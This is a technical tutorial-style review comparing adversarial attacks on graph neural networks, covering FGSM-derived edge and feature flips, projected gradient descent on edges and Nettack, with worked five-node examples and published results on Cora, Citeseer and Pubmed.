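# Comparing adversarial attacks on graph neural networks: FGSM, PGD and Nettack as baselines

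## Node classification and what an attacker can change

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for network data, such as papers and the citations between them or bank accounts and the transfers between them. GNNs are often used for node classification, which means predicting the class of each node (a paper's topic, say, or whether an account is fraudulent) when only some nodes have known labels. An adversarial attack on a GNN is a small, deliberate change to the network that makes the model err. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran six published attacks on Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, and allowed each attack to add or remove only one edge (a citation) per chosen paper. The attacks made a standard model misclassify between 26 and 32 per cent of the chosen papers, all of which it had previously classified correctly.

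### The graph and the model

Two matrices describe the data. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column for each of the N nodes, and its entry Aᵤᵥ is 1 if an edge joins nodes u and v and 0 otherwise. Edges have no direction here, so A is symmetric. The feature matrix X has one row per node and one column per feature. In many citation graphs, a feature stands for a word, and the entry is 1 if the paper contains that word. Most of the entries an attacker might change are therefore binary, so the natural unit of an attack is the flip, a change to one such entry, such as adding or removing an edge or switching a word feature on or off.

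Node classifiers often have to learn from few labels. Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced the standard model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. They trained it on the citation graph Cora with 20 labelled papers for each of seven topics, about 5 per cent of the nodes. On Pubmed, a larger citation graph, they used 60 labels for 19,717 papers. A classifier that used only each paper's words would have little information to learn from. The GCN also uses the words of the papers that each paper cites or is cited by, which helps as long as papers tend to cite others on the same topic.

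With two layers, the model is

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W⁽⁰⁾ ) · W⁽¹⁾ )

and it is easiest to read from the inside out. The weight matrix W⁽⁰⁾ turns each node's features into a shorter list of numbers. Multiplying by Â replaces each node's list with a weighted average of its own list and those of its neighbours. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second weight matrix, W⁽¹⁾, produces one score per class, and the outer Â averages those scores over the neighbours once more. Softmax then converts each node's scores into probabilities that sum to one, so that the entry of Z in row v and column c is the probability that node v belongs to class c. Training adjusts the two weight matrices by gradient descent until the labelled nodes receive high probabilities for their true classes.

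The matrix Â is A after two adjustments. Adding the identity matrix I gives every node an edge to itself, a self-loop, so that a node's own features count in its average. Degree normalisation then divides each entry by a factor that depends on how many neighbours the two nodes have. If dᵤ is the number of neighbours of u,

Âᵤᵥ = (A + I)ᵤᵥ / √( (dᵤ + 1)(dᵥ + 1) ).

The division stops the sums from growing with the number of neighbours. It also means that when an attacker adds an edge, every edge the two nodes already had is weakened, because their degrees rise.

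Each multiplication by Â carries information one step along the edges, so a two-layer GCN bases its prediction for a node on everything within two steps of it. More layers would reach further, but deeper GCNs tend to make the nodes' representations too similar to tell apart. Two layers remain the most common choice, according to *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026).

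The ReLU contributes little to accuracy on these graphs. *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) removes it, so the two weight matrices merge into a single matrix W and the model becomes softmax(Â²XW). Accuracy fell from 81.4 to 81.0 per cent on Cora and from 79.0 to 78.9 per cent on Pubmed, and rose by one percentage point on Citeseer, a third citation graph. The linear version makes it possible to work through an attack by hand.

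### The margin, and a graph of five nodes

A node's margin is the score of its true class minus the highest score of any other class. It measures how close the node is to being misclassified, and the model misclassifies the node when the margin is negative. Some papers compute the margin from the probabilities in Z and others from the raw scores before softmax. Softmax keeps the order of the classes, so the sign is the same either way, but the sizes differ and are not comparable between papers that use different scores.

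Suppose a graph has three nodes of class A (t, a and b) and two of class B (x and y), with edges t–a, t–b and x–y. Class A is unrelated to the matrix A. With the ReLU removed, a node's features matter only through their contribution to the class-A score minus the class-B score. If each A node contributes +1 and each B node −1, the margin of t is its value after two rounds of normalised averaging.

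Node t has two neighbours and every other node has one, so Â gives t a weight of 1/3 on itself and 1/√6 ≈ 0.408 on each of a and b. Each of the other four nodes has a weight of 1/2 on itself, and the edge x–y also has a weight of 1/2.

| Node | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | +1 | 1/3 + 2/√6 ≈ 1.150 | ≈ 1.125 |
| a and b | +1 | 1/2 + 1/√6 ≈ 0.908 | ≈ 0.924 |
| x and y | −1 | −1 | −1 |

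The last entry for t is 1/3 × 1.150 + 2 × 0.408 × 0.908, or exactly 4/9 + 5/(3√6), so t starts in class A with a comfortable margin of about 1.125. Unlike a true average, this value can exceed 1 because the weights in a row of Â need not sum to 1, and those of t sum to 1.15. The model gives class A a probability of about 0.75 and class B about 0.25, so the same prediction has a margin of 0.51 when measured in probabilities.

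In the exact figure, 4/9 is t's own contribution, including the part that travels out to a and b and comes back. The remaining 0.680 comes equally from a and b, while x and y add nothing because no path connects them to t. If an attacker changes the features of a until a contributes −1, and the model's weights stay the same, the contributions of a and b cancel. The margin of t then falls to 4/9, about 0.444, even though the attacker has not changed t's features or edges. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, trace both this weakness and the model's strength to its use of the neighbourhood. Image classifiers treat each picture independently, whereas a GCN predicts from the neighbourhood, so an attacker who controls part of the neighbourhood has some control over the prediction.

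### Why the test nodes are present in training

To process a labelled paper, the GCN uses the features of papers up to two steps away, most of which are unlabelled. Training therefore uses all of A and X, including the test nodes, and withholds only the test nodes' labels. This is called the transductive setting. In the inductive setting, the test nodes join the graph only after training.

Attacking a model after training is complicated when the test nodes were already in the training graph. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, argued that altering test nodes in this transductive setting also alters the training data, so a realistic experiment has to retrain the model on the altered graph. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, raised a different objection. If the defender has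 the clean graph from training, and only the attack changes it afterwards, the defender can store the clean graph and restore it before predicting. That defence is perfectly robust but would be useless on new data. A model can also learn something close to this defence unintentionally. Gosch and colleagues trained a flexible GNN on attacked versions of Cora, using guessed labels that an earlier model had derived from the clean graph, and its accuracy barely changed under severe attack because it had memorised those labels.

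Papers still differ in which setting they use. *EvA*, an attack paper from 2025, prefers the inductive setting for this reason and reports transductive results only for completeness, while Ngo and colleagues keep to the transductive setting. The objection matters most for claims about defences. An ordinary GCN has no stored clean graphs to fall back on, so the transductive setting seems tolerable for comparing attacks on undefended models, provided that all the attacks are tested in the same setting.

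### The terms of an attack

A structure attack changes edges, and a feature attack changes node features. Which is more plausible depends on the application. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) gives the example of fraud detection at a bank, where a criminal can stage fake transactions, which are edges, but will find it harder to alter a customer's recorded age. Some attacks inject new nodes instead, but the baselines discussed below do not.

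Attacks also differ in whether they are meant to get one chosen node misclassified (targeted) or to lower accuracy over all test nodes (global). The usual measure for targeted attacks is the misclassification rate, the share of evaluated nodes that the model gets wrong after the attack. The experimenter normally attacks each of these nodes separately, starting from the clean graph each time, whereas a global attack produces one altered graph for all nodes. The word "untargeted" has two meanings in the literature. In the survey by Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, it means global, but *Blackknife* (2026) uses it for an attack on a single node where any wrong class will do.

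For targeted attacks, Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target from the attacker nodes, which the attacker controls. The attacker can change only the features of attacker nodes and can flip only edges that have an attacker node on at least one end. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, the attacker nodes don't include the target, as in the five-node graph, where the attacker rewrites node a. A fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to change the prediction for another account is carrying out an influencer attack.

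Attacks also differ in timing. An evasion attack changes the graph after the model is trained, so the weights stay fixed. A poisoning attack changes it before training, so the model learns its weights from the altered graph. Poisoning is harder to plan because the exact effect of a flip appears only after retraining, and an attacker cannot retrain for every candidate. In experiments, however, the same flips are often used for both. Ngo and colleagues attack a node, record the prediction of the model trained on the clean graph, then retrain on the altered graph and record the prediction again. A published figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it was measured before or after retraining.

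The victim model is the one whose errors are measured. A white-box attacker has its weights, the graph and the training labels. A gray-box attacker has the graph and the labels but not the model, so it trains a surrogate model, chooses flips that work against the surrogate, and relies on them also working against the victim. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) argues that the gray-box setting is realistic for citation networks, where anyone can look up the links, texts and topics on Google Scholar but the model is proprietary.

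"Black-box" is the loosest of these terms and covers attackers with different knowledge. Jin and colleagues use it for an attacker who has neither the weights nor the training labels but can query the model for its outputs. *PEANUT* (2026) assumes roughly this kind of attacker, who reads the model's final outputs, and calls the setting "restricted black-box". The attacker in *Blackknife* sees no outputs but knows the true label of every target. Neither of these last two attackers is clearly weaker than the other.

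The last part of the setup is the budget, Δ, which is the largest number of edge flips an attack may make. Each flip counts once, although it changes two entries of the symmetric matrix A. The size of Δ is a matter of convention, but even small values create a large search. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, each a possible flip, and nearly seven trillion ways to choose two of them. A direct attack on one node has only 2,707 options for the first flip. Attacks with a wider choice of edges or a larger budget cannot try every combination, and they differ mainly in the shortcut they use.

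### Three baselines built for different purposes

Researchers usually compare new attacks with three older ones. The first is a family of gradient attacks derived from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which was devised for images. Its common form on graphs is the fast gradient attack (FGA), which flips one edge at a time. The second is projected gradient descent (PGD) on edges, from *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019). PGD treats each flip as a fraction between 0 and 1 during the search. The third is Nettack, by Zügner and colleagues, which scores candidate flips on a linear surrogate model. These attacks are hard to compare fairly because they were designed for different tasks. Jin and colleagues classify PGD as a white-box global attack on edges, FGA as a white-box targeted attack on edges, and Nettack as a gray-box targeted attack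 on edges and features. To put all three in one table, an experimenter has to alter at least one, for instance by restricting PGD to the edges of a single target or denying Nettack its feature flips, and each alteration can favour one of the attacks. Ngo and colleagues also found that the choice of target nodes and the way the victim model was trained can change an attack's measured strength enough to distort the comparison.

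## FGSM: from image pixels to node features and edges

The fast gradient sign method began as a way to fool image classifiers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). From an image x with a known label, it produces the altered image

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the true label. Its gradient, ∇ₓ loss, has one entry per pixel, which gives how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so FGSM moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, in the direction that raises the loss. The attack needs one gradient calculation.

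Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that FGSM works because neural networks behave almost linearly. If the loss were linear in the pixels, with gradient g, the step would raise it by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …), the largest increase possible without changing any pixel by more than ε. Each term is tiny, but an image has thousands of pixels, so the sum can be large. In one of their tests, a network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), stress that the method was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change that works.

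The formula fails on binary features, such as those that record whether a paper contains a word. Suppose a paper has four such features, (1, 0, 0, 1), and the loss has gradients (0.8, −0.6, 0.3, −0.1). With ε = 0.1, FGSM returns (1.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.9), which is invalid because each entry must be 0 or 1. It also changes all four entries, and would change all 1,433 features of a paper in Cora. This is because ε limits how far each entry moves, whereas the budget Δ of a graph attack limits how many entries change. Raising ε to 1 and clipping the result to between 0 and 1 gives a binary vector, (1, 0, 1, 0), but this flips every entry whose flip would raise the loss according to the gradient, no matter how many there are or how little each one adds.

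### One flip at a time

The version for binary entries keeps the gradient and replaces the uniform step with a choice of flips:

1. Calculate the gradient of the target's loss for every entry the attacker may change. The loss uses the target's true class or, if the attacker does not know it, the class the model predicts on the clean graph.
2. Discard the entries that cannot move in the useful direction. A 0 can only rise, so it needs a positive gradient. A 1 can only fall, so it needs a negative one.
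3. Flip the remaining entry with the largest absolute gradient.
4. Recompute the gradient on the altered graph and repeat until the budget runs out. A cheaper version skips the recomputation and flips the top Δ entries of the first ranking.

For an entry with value x and gradient g, the predicted rise in the loss from a flip is (1 − 2x)g. In the example this gives −0.8, −0.6, +0.3 and +0.1. The first two features have the largest absolute gradients, but flipping them is predicted to lower the loss, because the paper already contains the first word and lacks the second. Only the third and fourth features can usefully change, and the attack adds the third word first. A program that omitted step 2 and flipped the entry with the largest absolute gradient would delete the first word, which would be expected to lower the loss by 0.8 and make the model more accurate.

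For features, the gradient's prediction can be exact. Zügner and colleagues note that in a GCN without the ReLU, the margin is linear in X and each feature affects it independently, as long as the same rival class stays in second place. In the five-node graph, node a's value has a coefficient of 0.340 in t's margin, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.680 when a changes from +1 to −1, equal to the fall worked out earlier. Recomputing the gradient after each feature flip would not improve the prediction here. It can help in a GCN with the ReLU, because a flip may switch some hidden units on or off.

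### Continuous features

Some graphs have features that are measurements or embeddings from another model. A small signed step makes sense for these, if the attacker sets its size. The most detailed procedures come from papers on influence maximisation, the problem of choosing a few nodes in a network so that an effect spreads from them to as many others as possible. In these attacks, the attacker picks a small set of nodes and alters their features to try to lower accuracy across the whole graph.

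Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, assume an attacker who sees neither the victim's weights nor its predictions. They train 20 GCNs of their own on different splits of the data and average each feature's loss gradient over all nodes. From the features whose average gradient has the same sign in at least 80 per cent of the models, they select the strongest, a number equal to 2 per cent of all features (about 29 on Cora). The attacker shifts each selected feature by a fixed amount λ in the direction of its gradient, making the same changes to every chosen node. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) used the same two-step design but took the gradients from the victim itself, so its attacker had some knowledge of the model.

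Wang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, use a similar rule to attack models that classify whole graphs. Let Gⱼ be the sum of feature j's loss gradients over all nodes. The change to feature j is then

εⱼ = λ · sign(Gⱼ) if |Gⱼ| is among the K largest, and 0 otherwise.

This is FGSM with a limit on the number of features. The attacker now has two budgets, K and λ, and a comparison has to fix both.

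The value of λ can make a result hard to interpret. On Cora, Ma and colleagues altered 1 per cent of the nodes and lowered a GCN's accuracy from 85.5 to 68.8 per cent, while the same feature changes on randomly chosen nodes lowered it to 77.6. They used λ = 10, which is ten times the difference between a missing word and a present one, because Cora's features are binary. Every method used the same feature changes, so the experiment still serves its purpose of comparing ways to choose nodes, but its results cannot be compared with those of an attack that flips word features between 0 and 1.

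*GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids impossible values by giving each feature a lower and an upper bound. It plans the attack on a linear GCN, where each feature has a fixed coefficient in the score difference the attacker wants to increase. The best value for a feature is its upper bound if the coefficient is positive and its lower bound if it is negative. The attacker makes only the most useful changes, up to a set number. With bounds of 0 and 1, every altered feature ends at 0 or 1, so the same rule works for binary features, where the attacker only has to choose which ones to flip.

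For continuous data, the bounds on feature values largely determine how strong the attack can be. On Reddit, a graph of online posts, Yang and colleagues let each altered feature take any value between the smallest and largest anywhere in the dataset. They changed up to 5 per cent of the features on 0.1 per cent of the nodes. Accuracy fell from 94.1 to 73.1 per cent for a GCN, and from 93.4 to 16.4 per cent for a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Yang and colleagues attribute these large drops to the wide range. Bounds taken from each feature's own range would be stricter and easier to defend as realistic.

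### Edge attacks related to FGSM

Most gradient attacks on single nodes flip edges. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that feature changes alone generally failed to change a target's predicted class. Their explanation is that flipping a feature alters one number in a node's feature list, a change that the target's other neighbours can outweigh, whereas a new edge brings in a neighbour's entire list.

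The same four steps work for edges, with entries of A in place of entries of X. Each undirected edge has two entries in A, so the attacker adds or averages their gradients. Several attacks follow this pattern, and it is not always clear from a paper which one "FGSM" refers to. In some software, the name also refers to an attack on the features of newly injected nodes.

The FGSM baseline in the Nettack paper is the least clearly specified. Zügner and colleagues describe it only as FGSM used for a direct attack, with the result kept binary, and do not state whether it flips edges, features or both. It could flip edges, because it reduced the share of Cora targets that DeepWalk classified correctly from 82 to 10 per cent in a test that allowed only structure attacks. DeepWalk learns from random walks along the edges and ignores features. It remains unclear whether the baseline also flipped features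 when attacking a GCN. Anyone who reimplements it should state which entries it may change, especially when comparing it with Nettack, which can change both edges and features.

*Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) specifies FGA in full. The attacker trains a GCN on the clean graph and keeps its weights fixed while planning the attack. The attacker then calculates the gradient of the target's loss for every pair of nodes, averages the two entries for each pair, discards the unusable pairs and flips the one with the largest absolute gradient. After each flip, the attacker recomputes the gradient on the altered graph and repeats the selection until the budget is reached. Besides this direct attack, the paper describes an indirect version, which flips only edges that do not touch the target, and an unlimited version, which may flip any edge.

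Chen and colleagues attacked 20 random nodes per class with up to 20 flips each and retrained the GCN afterwards. Polblogs, in the table below, is a network of 1,490 political blogs. A failed attack counts as 20 flips in the mean.

| FGA version | Cora: success | Cora: mean flips | Polblogs: success | Polblogs: mean flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 100% | 2.54 | 87.9% | 8.42 |
| Direct | 100% | 3.21 | 85.7% | 8.82 |
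| Indirect | 88.3% | 6.77 | 25.5% | 17.61 |

A budget of 20 is very large for Cora, where the average paper has four neighbours, which probably explains much of the indirect version's success. On Polblogs the average blog has about 26 neighbours, and changes elsewhere in the network rarely outweigh their influence. The flips also worked on models that Chen and colleagues had not planned them for. Direct FGA succeeded against DeepWalk for 97.2 per cent of the Cora targets. An attacker without access to the victim model can therefore run FGA on a surrogate, even though surveys class it as a white-box attack. FGA is still used as a baseline, for example by Ngo and colleagues, who ran it alongside Nettack and PGD in 2026.

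*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces GradArgmax, which is similar to FGA. GradArgmax assigns a coefficient to every pair of nodes, 1 if an edge joins them and 0 if not, and differentiates the loss with respect to these coefficients. It then greedily adds edges with large positive gradients and deletes edges with large negative ones. Because it considers every pair, its computation grows with the square of the number of nodes, which Dai and colleagues consider too much for large graphs. A direct attack avoids most of this computation because it needs only the target's row and column of the adjacency matrix.

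In their node classification experiment, however, Dai and colleagues let GradArgmax delete only one edge, within two steps of the target, and add none, which is far less than its definition permits. Its published scores therefore measure a much weaker attacker than Chen and colleagues' scores for FGA, although the two methods are nearly the same.

### Why a gradient misjudges a whole flip

A gradient describes a very small change, but an edge is either present or absent, so the gradient can badly mispredict the effect of adding one. In the five-node graph, t has the class-A neighbours a and b, while the class-B nodes x and y are joined only to each other. If the attacker could add the edge t–x gradually, with a weight w rising from 0 to 1, the degree term would rise from 3 to 4 for t and from 2 to 3 for x. The slope of t's margin at w = 0 is −0.93, so the gradient predicts that the full edge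 will lower the margin by 0.93. The actual fall is 0.49, from 1.125 to 0.640.

The slope flattens for two reasons. First, degree normalisation divides the new edge's weight by terms that grow as that weight increases. Second, some of t's own class-A signal travels to x and back, which supports the correct prediction. This return signal grows with the square of w, so it contributes nothing to the slope at w = 0, but it adds 1/12 to the margin once the edge is complete.

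Deleting t–a produces the opposite error. The gradient predicts that the margin will fall by 0.014, but it actually falls by 0.125, about nine times as much. The edge's weight has little effect near w = 1, and halving it would lower the margin by only 0.020. Most of the fall happens as the weight drops from 0.5 to 0, which the gradient at w = 1 does not reflect.

| State of the graph | Flip | Predicted change in margin | True change |
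|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Add t–x | −0.93 | −0.49 |
| Clean | Delete t–a | −0.014 | −0.125 |
| After adding t–x | Add t–y | −0.55 | −0.27 |
| After adding t–x | Delete t–a | −0.13 | −0.27 |

On the clean graph, the errors do not change which flip is chosen, because adding t–x is the better of the two by either measure. At the second step, the gradient estimates that adding t–y is four times as damaging as deleting t–a, although the two flips are practically equal. In this graph, the gradient overestimates the effect of additions and underestimates that of deletions, and recomputing it after the first flip does not remove the bias. Wu and colleagues observed that attacks tend to add edges more often than they remove them. Gradient error cannot be the whole reason, since they saw the same tendency in Nettack, which calculates the exact effect of each flip on its surrogate.

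The gradient can even have the wrong sign. Suppose t has five class-A neighbours instead of two, none of them with any other edges. According to the gradient, deleting t's edge to one of them would raise the margin by 0.002, so step 2 discards the flip. Deleting the edge actually lowers the margin by 0.081. Zügner and colleagues found such errors on real data when they plotted the gradient for entries of A against the actual change in loss. The gradient was often a poor approximation, and in two of their plots the signs disagreed. They blame this for FGSM performing worse than Nettack. *Projective Ranking-based GNN Evasion Attacks* (2022) makes the same objection to GradArgmax, arguing that local gradients are unsuitable for measuring how much a flip helps the attacker.

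Dai and colleagues' experiment is evidence that the errors sometimes matter little. They compared GradArgmax with an exhaustive search, which tries every permitted deletion and so finds the best result any attack could achieve.

| Accuracy of a GCN | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.6% | 81.0% | 79.9% | 88.7% |
| GradArgmax, one deletion | 63.0% | 71.3% | 72.4% | 86.3% |
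| Exhaustive search, one deletion | 62.5% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 85.2% |

GradArgmax did more than 90% of the possible damage on the three citation graphs and about two-thirds on Finance, a network of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards. An attack only needs to rank the candidate flips correctly, and if the gradient underestimates the effect of all deletions by a similar factor, their ranking stays the same. Ranking is harder when the attack can add edges as well as delete them, or when its budget allows several flips.

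### Integrated gradients

Wu and colleagues tried to correct the error by averaging gradients along a path. They give a simple example of the problem. The function ReLU(x) rises by 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, but they take its gradient at 0 to be 0, so an attacker at that point would expect no change. Integrated gradients, a technique devised to explain the predictions of neural networks, measure the slope all the way from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. The score of entry i is

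IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the function under study and α is the fraction of the path covered. In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over m points. For images, the baseline is usually a black picture. For deleting edges, Wu and colleagues start from an adjacency matrix of zeros and move towards A. For adding edges, they start from a matrix of ones, in which every node is joined to every other. They treat feature flips in the same way. The attack is called IG-FGSM when F is the loss and IG-JSMA when F is the predicted score of a class. JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach, is an older image attack that changes the inputs with the most influence on the class scores.

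If only one edge changed along the path, the integral would equal the true effect of that flip. For t–x, averaging the slope over all weights from 0 to 1 gives exactly −0.49. But every candidate edge would then need its own path, and flipping each edge and rerunning the model would take less computation. Wu and colleagues instead change the whole matrix at once, so m gradients score all the deletions and another m score all the additions. As a result, the path runs through graphs quite unlike the real one, and an edge's score is no longer the exact effect of flipping it. It is also unclear from their printed formula for additions what values the other entries take along the path, so anyone who reimplements the method has to choose them.

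To check the approximation, Wu and colleagues removed edges and nodes one at a time around a single target and recorded how its predicted score changed. Most edges made little difference, but ordinary gradients assigned some importance to almost all of them. Integrated gradients with 20 points closely matched the measured effects. Wu and colleagues recommend more points for targets with small margins.

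In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues attacked 40 nodes: the ten with the highest prediction scores, the ten with the lowest and 20 chosen at random. They used the labels of a tenth of the nodes for training and another tenth for validation. All the baselines used direct attacks, and the GCN was retrained after each one. IG-JSMA ranks all candidate edges and features once, then flips them in that order. The table gives the average margin in probabilities, which can be as low as −1, followed by the share of targets still classified correctly.

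| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −0.833 (2.5%) | −0.777 (2.5%) |
| JSMA | −0.828 (0%) | −0.806 (5%) |
| Nettack | −0.839 (2.5%) | −0.787 (2.5%) |
| IG-JSMA | −0.897 (0%) | −0.876 (2.5%) |

In a separate test on 100 random nodes, using integrated gradients instead of ordinary ones in JSMA reduced the share of nodes still classified correctly from 4 to 0 per cent on Cora, from 6 to 1 per cent on Citeseer and from 4 to 1 per cent on Polblogs.

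The improvement is consistent but small, and the experiment left little room for a larger one. With 40 targets, 2.5 per cent is a single node, and ordinary FGSM had already made the model misclassify all but one of them in each dataset. The lower margins mean the model was more confident in its wrong answers, but most attackers care more about whether the answers are wrong. The figures are also for IG-JSMA. Wu and colleagues define IG-FGSM but report no separate scores for it, so their experiment supports it only by analogy. A test with one or two flips per target, where ordinary gradients still fail on many nodes, would show more clearly whether the extra gradient calculations are worthwhile.

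## PGD on graph edges

Unlike FGA, which makes a whole flip at every step, projected gradient descent (PGD) gives every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1, adjusts all the numbers together over many gradient steps, and converts them into flips only at the end. Xu and colleagues designed it mainly as a global evasion attack for an attacker who has the victim's weights, though an extra constraint can confine it to the edges of chosen targets.

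### Fractional flips

Let S be a symmetric matrix whose entry Sᵤᵥ is 1 if the attacker flips the pair u and v, and 0 otherwise. A second matrix, C, records what each flip would do. Its entry is +1 where the graph has no edge, −1 where it has one, and 0 on the diagonal. The altered graph is then

A′ = A + C ∘ S,

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. In the five-node graph, the entry of C is +1 for t–x and −1 for t–a, so setting the matching entries of S to 1 adds the first edge and deletes the second. Because S is symmetric, the attacker needs only the entries above the diagonal. There are N(N−1)/2 of them, or ten for five nodes. Written out as a list s, they must add up to no more than the budget Δ.

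Since the attacker cannot try every list of zeros and ones, Xu and colleagues relax the problem and let each entry of s take any value from 0 to 1. An entry of 0.5 for t–x produces an edge of weight 0.5, which the GCN formula accepts without change. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Start from an initial s, for instance all zeros.
2. Calculate the gradient g of the attack loss for every entry of s, with the model's weights fixed.
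3. Move every entry against its gradient: a = s − ηg, where η is the step size.
4. Project a back onto the allowed region, in which every entry lies between 0 and 1 and the sum is at most Δ. The result is the new s.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then draw a graph of whole flips from the final s.

Unlike a greedy attack, PGD can reverse itself. A pair that looks promising early on can lose its weight to a better one later.

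### Two attack losses

The attack loss is a number that falls as the attack succeeds, and the attacker adds it up over all nodes. Let p be the probability that the model gives to a node's true class, and q the highest probability it gives to any other class. Xu and colleagues tested two losses per node:

- cross-entropy (CE): log p
- Carlini–Wagner (CW): max(p − q, −κ)

The CE loss is the negative of the loss that training normally minimises. It keeps falling as p approaches zero, so the attacker can keep lowering it on nodes the model already misclassifies. The CW loss adapts an idea from Carlini and Wagner's image attacks. It equals the margin, measured in probabilities, until the margin falls to −κ, and then stays constant. With κ = 0, the attacker gains nothing more from a node once the model misclassifies it. With a larger κ, the attacker also gains from making the model somewhat more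 confident in the wrong class.

Both losses depend on each node's true class, which an attacker may not know for the test nodes. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues used labels predicted by a separately trained model instead.

### Projecting onto the budget

The projection finds the allowed list s that is closest to a, meaning that it minimises

½(s₁ − a₁)² + ½(s₂ − a₂)² + …

If clipping every entry of a to between 0 and 1 already brings the sum down to Δ or less, the clipped list is the answer. Otherwise the budget binds, and a Lagrange multiplier μ acts as a price on each unit of it. Adding μsᵢ to each term separates the problem into one small problem per entry. Setting the derivative sᵢ − aᵢ + μ to zero gives sᵢ = aᵢ − μ, which the attack then clips:

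sᵢ = clip(aᵢ − μ, 0, 1), with μ chosen so that the entries sum to Δ.

The sum of the clipped entries never increases as μ rises, so bisection finds the right value. Every clipped entry is 1 at μ = min(a) − 1 and 0 at μ = max(a), so the right value lies between these two points.

For a = (0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1) and a budget of 1, the entries sum to 2.1, so the budget binds. Bisection starts from the interval between −0.9 and 0.9 and tries 0, 0.45, 0.225 and 0.3375, which give sums of 2.1, 0.8, 1.325 and 1.025. It converges on μ = 0.35, and the projected list is (0.55, 0.45, 0, 0). Eleven halvings are enough to find μ to within 0.001.

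Subtracting a constant removes the weak candidates and concentrates the budget on the strong ones. Dividing a by 2.1 would also meet the budget, but it would give (0.43, 0.38, 0.14, 0.05), which leaves some weight on every pair.

### Drawing whole flips

The final s still contains fractions, and a citation cannot be 55 per cent present. The attacker treats each entry as the probability of making that flip and draws each one independently. For (0.55, 0.45, 0, 0), the possible outcomes are:

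| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only the first flip | 30.25% |
| Only the second flip | 20.25% |
| No flip | 24.75% |
| Both flips, over budget | 24.75% |

The projection enforces the budget only on average, so about a quarter of the draws use none of it and another quarter exceed it. Xu and colleagues therefore draw K = 20 lists, discard those over budget and keep the best of the rest. Their algorithm selects the draw with the lowest attack loss, but in their experiments they took the one with the highest misclassification rate. A reimplementation should state which rule it uses.

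Larger budgets make an empty draw unlikely but still leave some flips unused. Suppose s has 500 entries of 0.5 and the budget is 250. The number of flips in a draw then has a standard deviation of about 11, and a typical valid draw uses about nine fewer flips than the budget allows. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) replaced the first draw with the Δ largest entries of s. This candidate is always valid, although they note that it may introduce a bias.

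*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) extends the same sequence of relaxing, optimising and sampling to graphs in which two accounts can share many transactions. An adjacency matrix would merge these parallel edges, so the attack learns a probability of redirecting each edge and a probability for each possible new endpoint, then samples K graphs within the budget.

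### When the model retrains

In a poisoning attack, the weights W respond to the flips. Xu and colleagues express this as a min-max problem:

minimise over s the maximum over W of f(s, W),

where f is the total attack loss. The attacker chooses s to make f small, and retraining chooses weights that make it large again. The algorithm alternates between the two. In the experiments, it took 20 gradient steps on the weights for every PGD step on s, then drew whole flips at the end as before.

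This is only a rough model of retraining. The printed formula adjusts the weights using the loss over all nodes, whereas a real victim model trains only on its labelled nodes. The alternating method also holds the weights fixed when it updates s, so it never calculates how flipping an edge would change training.

### The 2019 results

Xu and colleagues tested the attacks on Cora and Citeseer, with a budget of 5 per cent of the number of edges. They trained the GCN on 140 labelled nodes for Cora and 120 for Citeseer, measured errors on 1,000 test nodes and averaged them over five splits. PGD ran for 200 steps, with a step size of 200/√t at step t.

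They compared it with three other attacks. DICE deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, without using gradients. Meta-Self, the poisoning attack from Zügner and Günnemann's paper on meta learning, differentiates through the training process and flips one edge at a time. The greedy attack is Meta-Self without the retraining. The table gives misclassification rates.

| Model tested | Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
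|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| Fixed | DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Fixed | Meta-Self | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| Fixed | Greedy | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| Fixed | CE-PGD | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| Fixed | CW-PGD | 27.8% | 37.1% |
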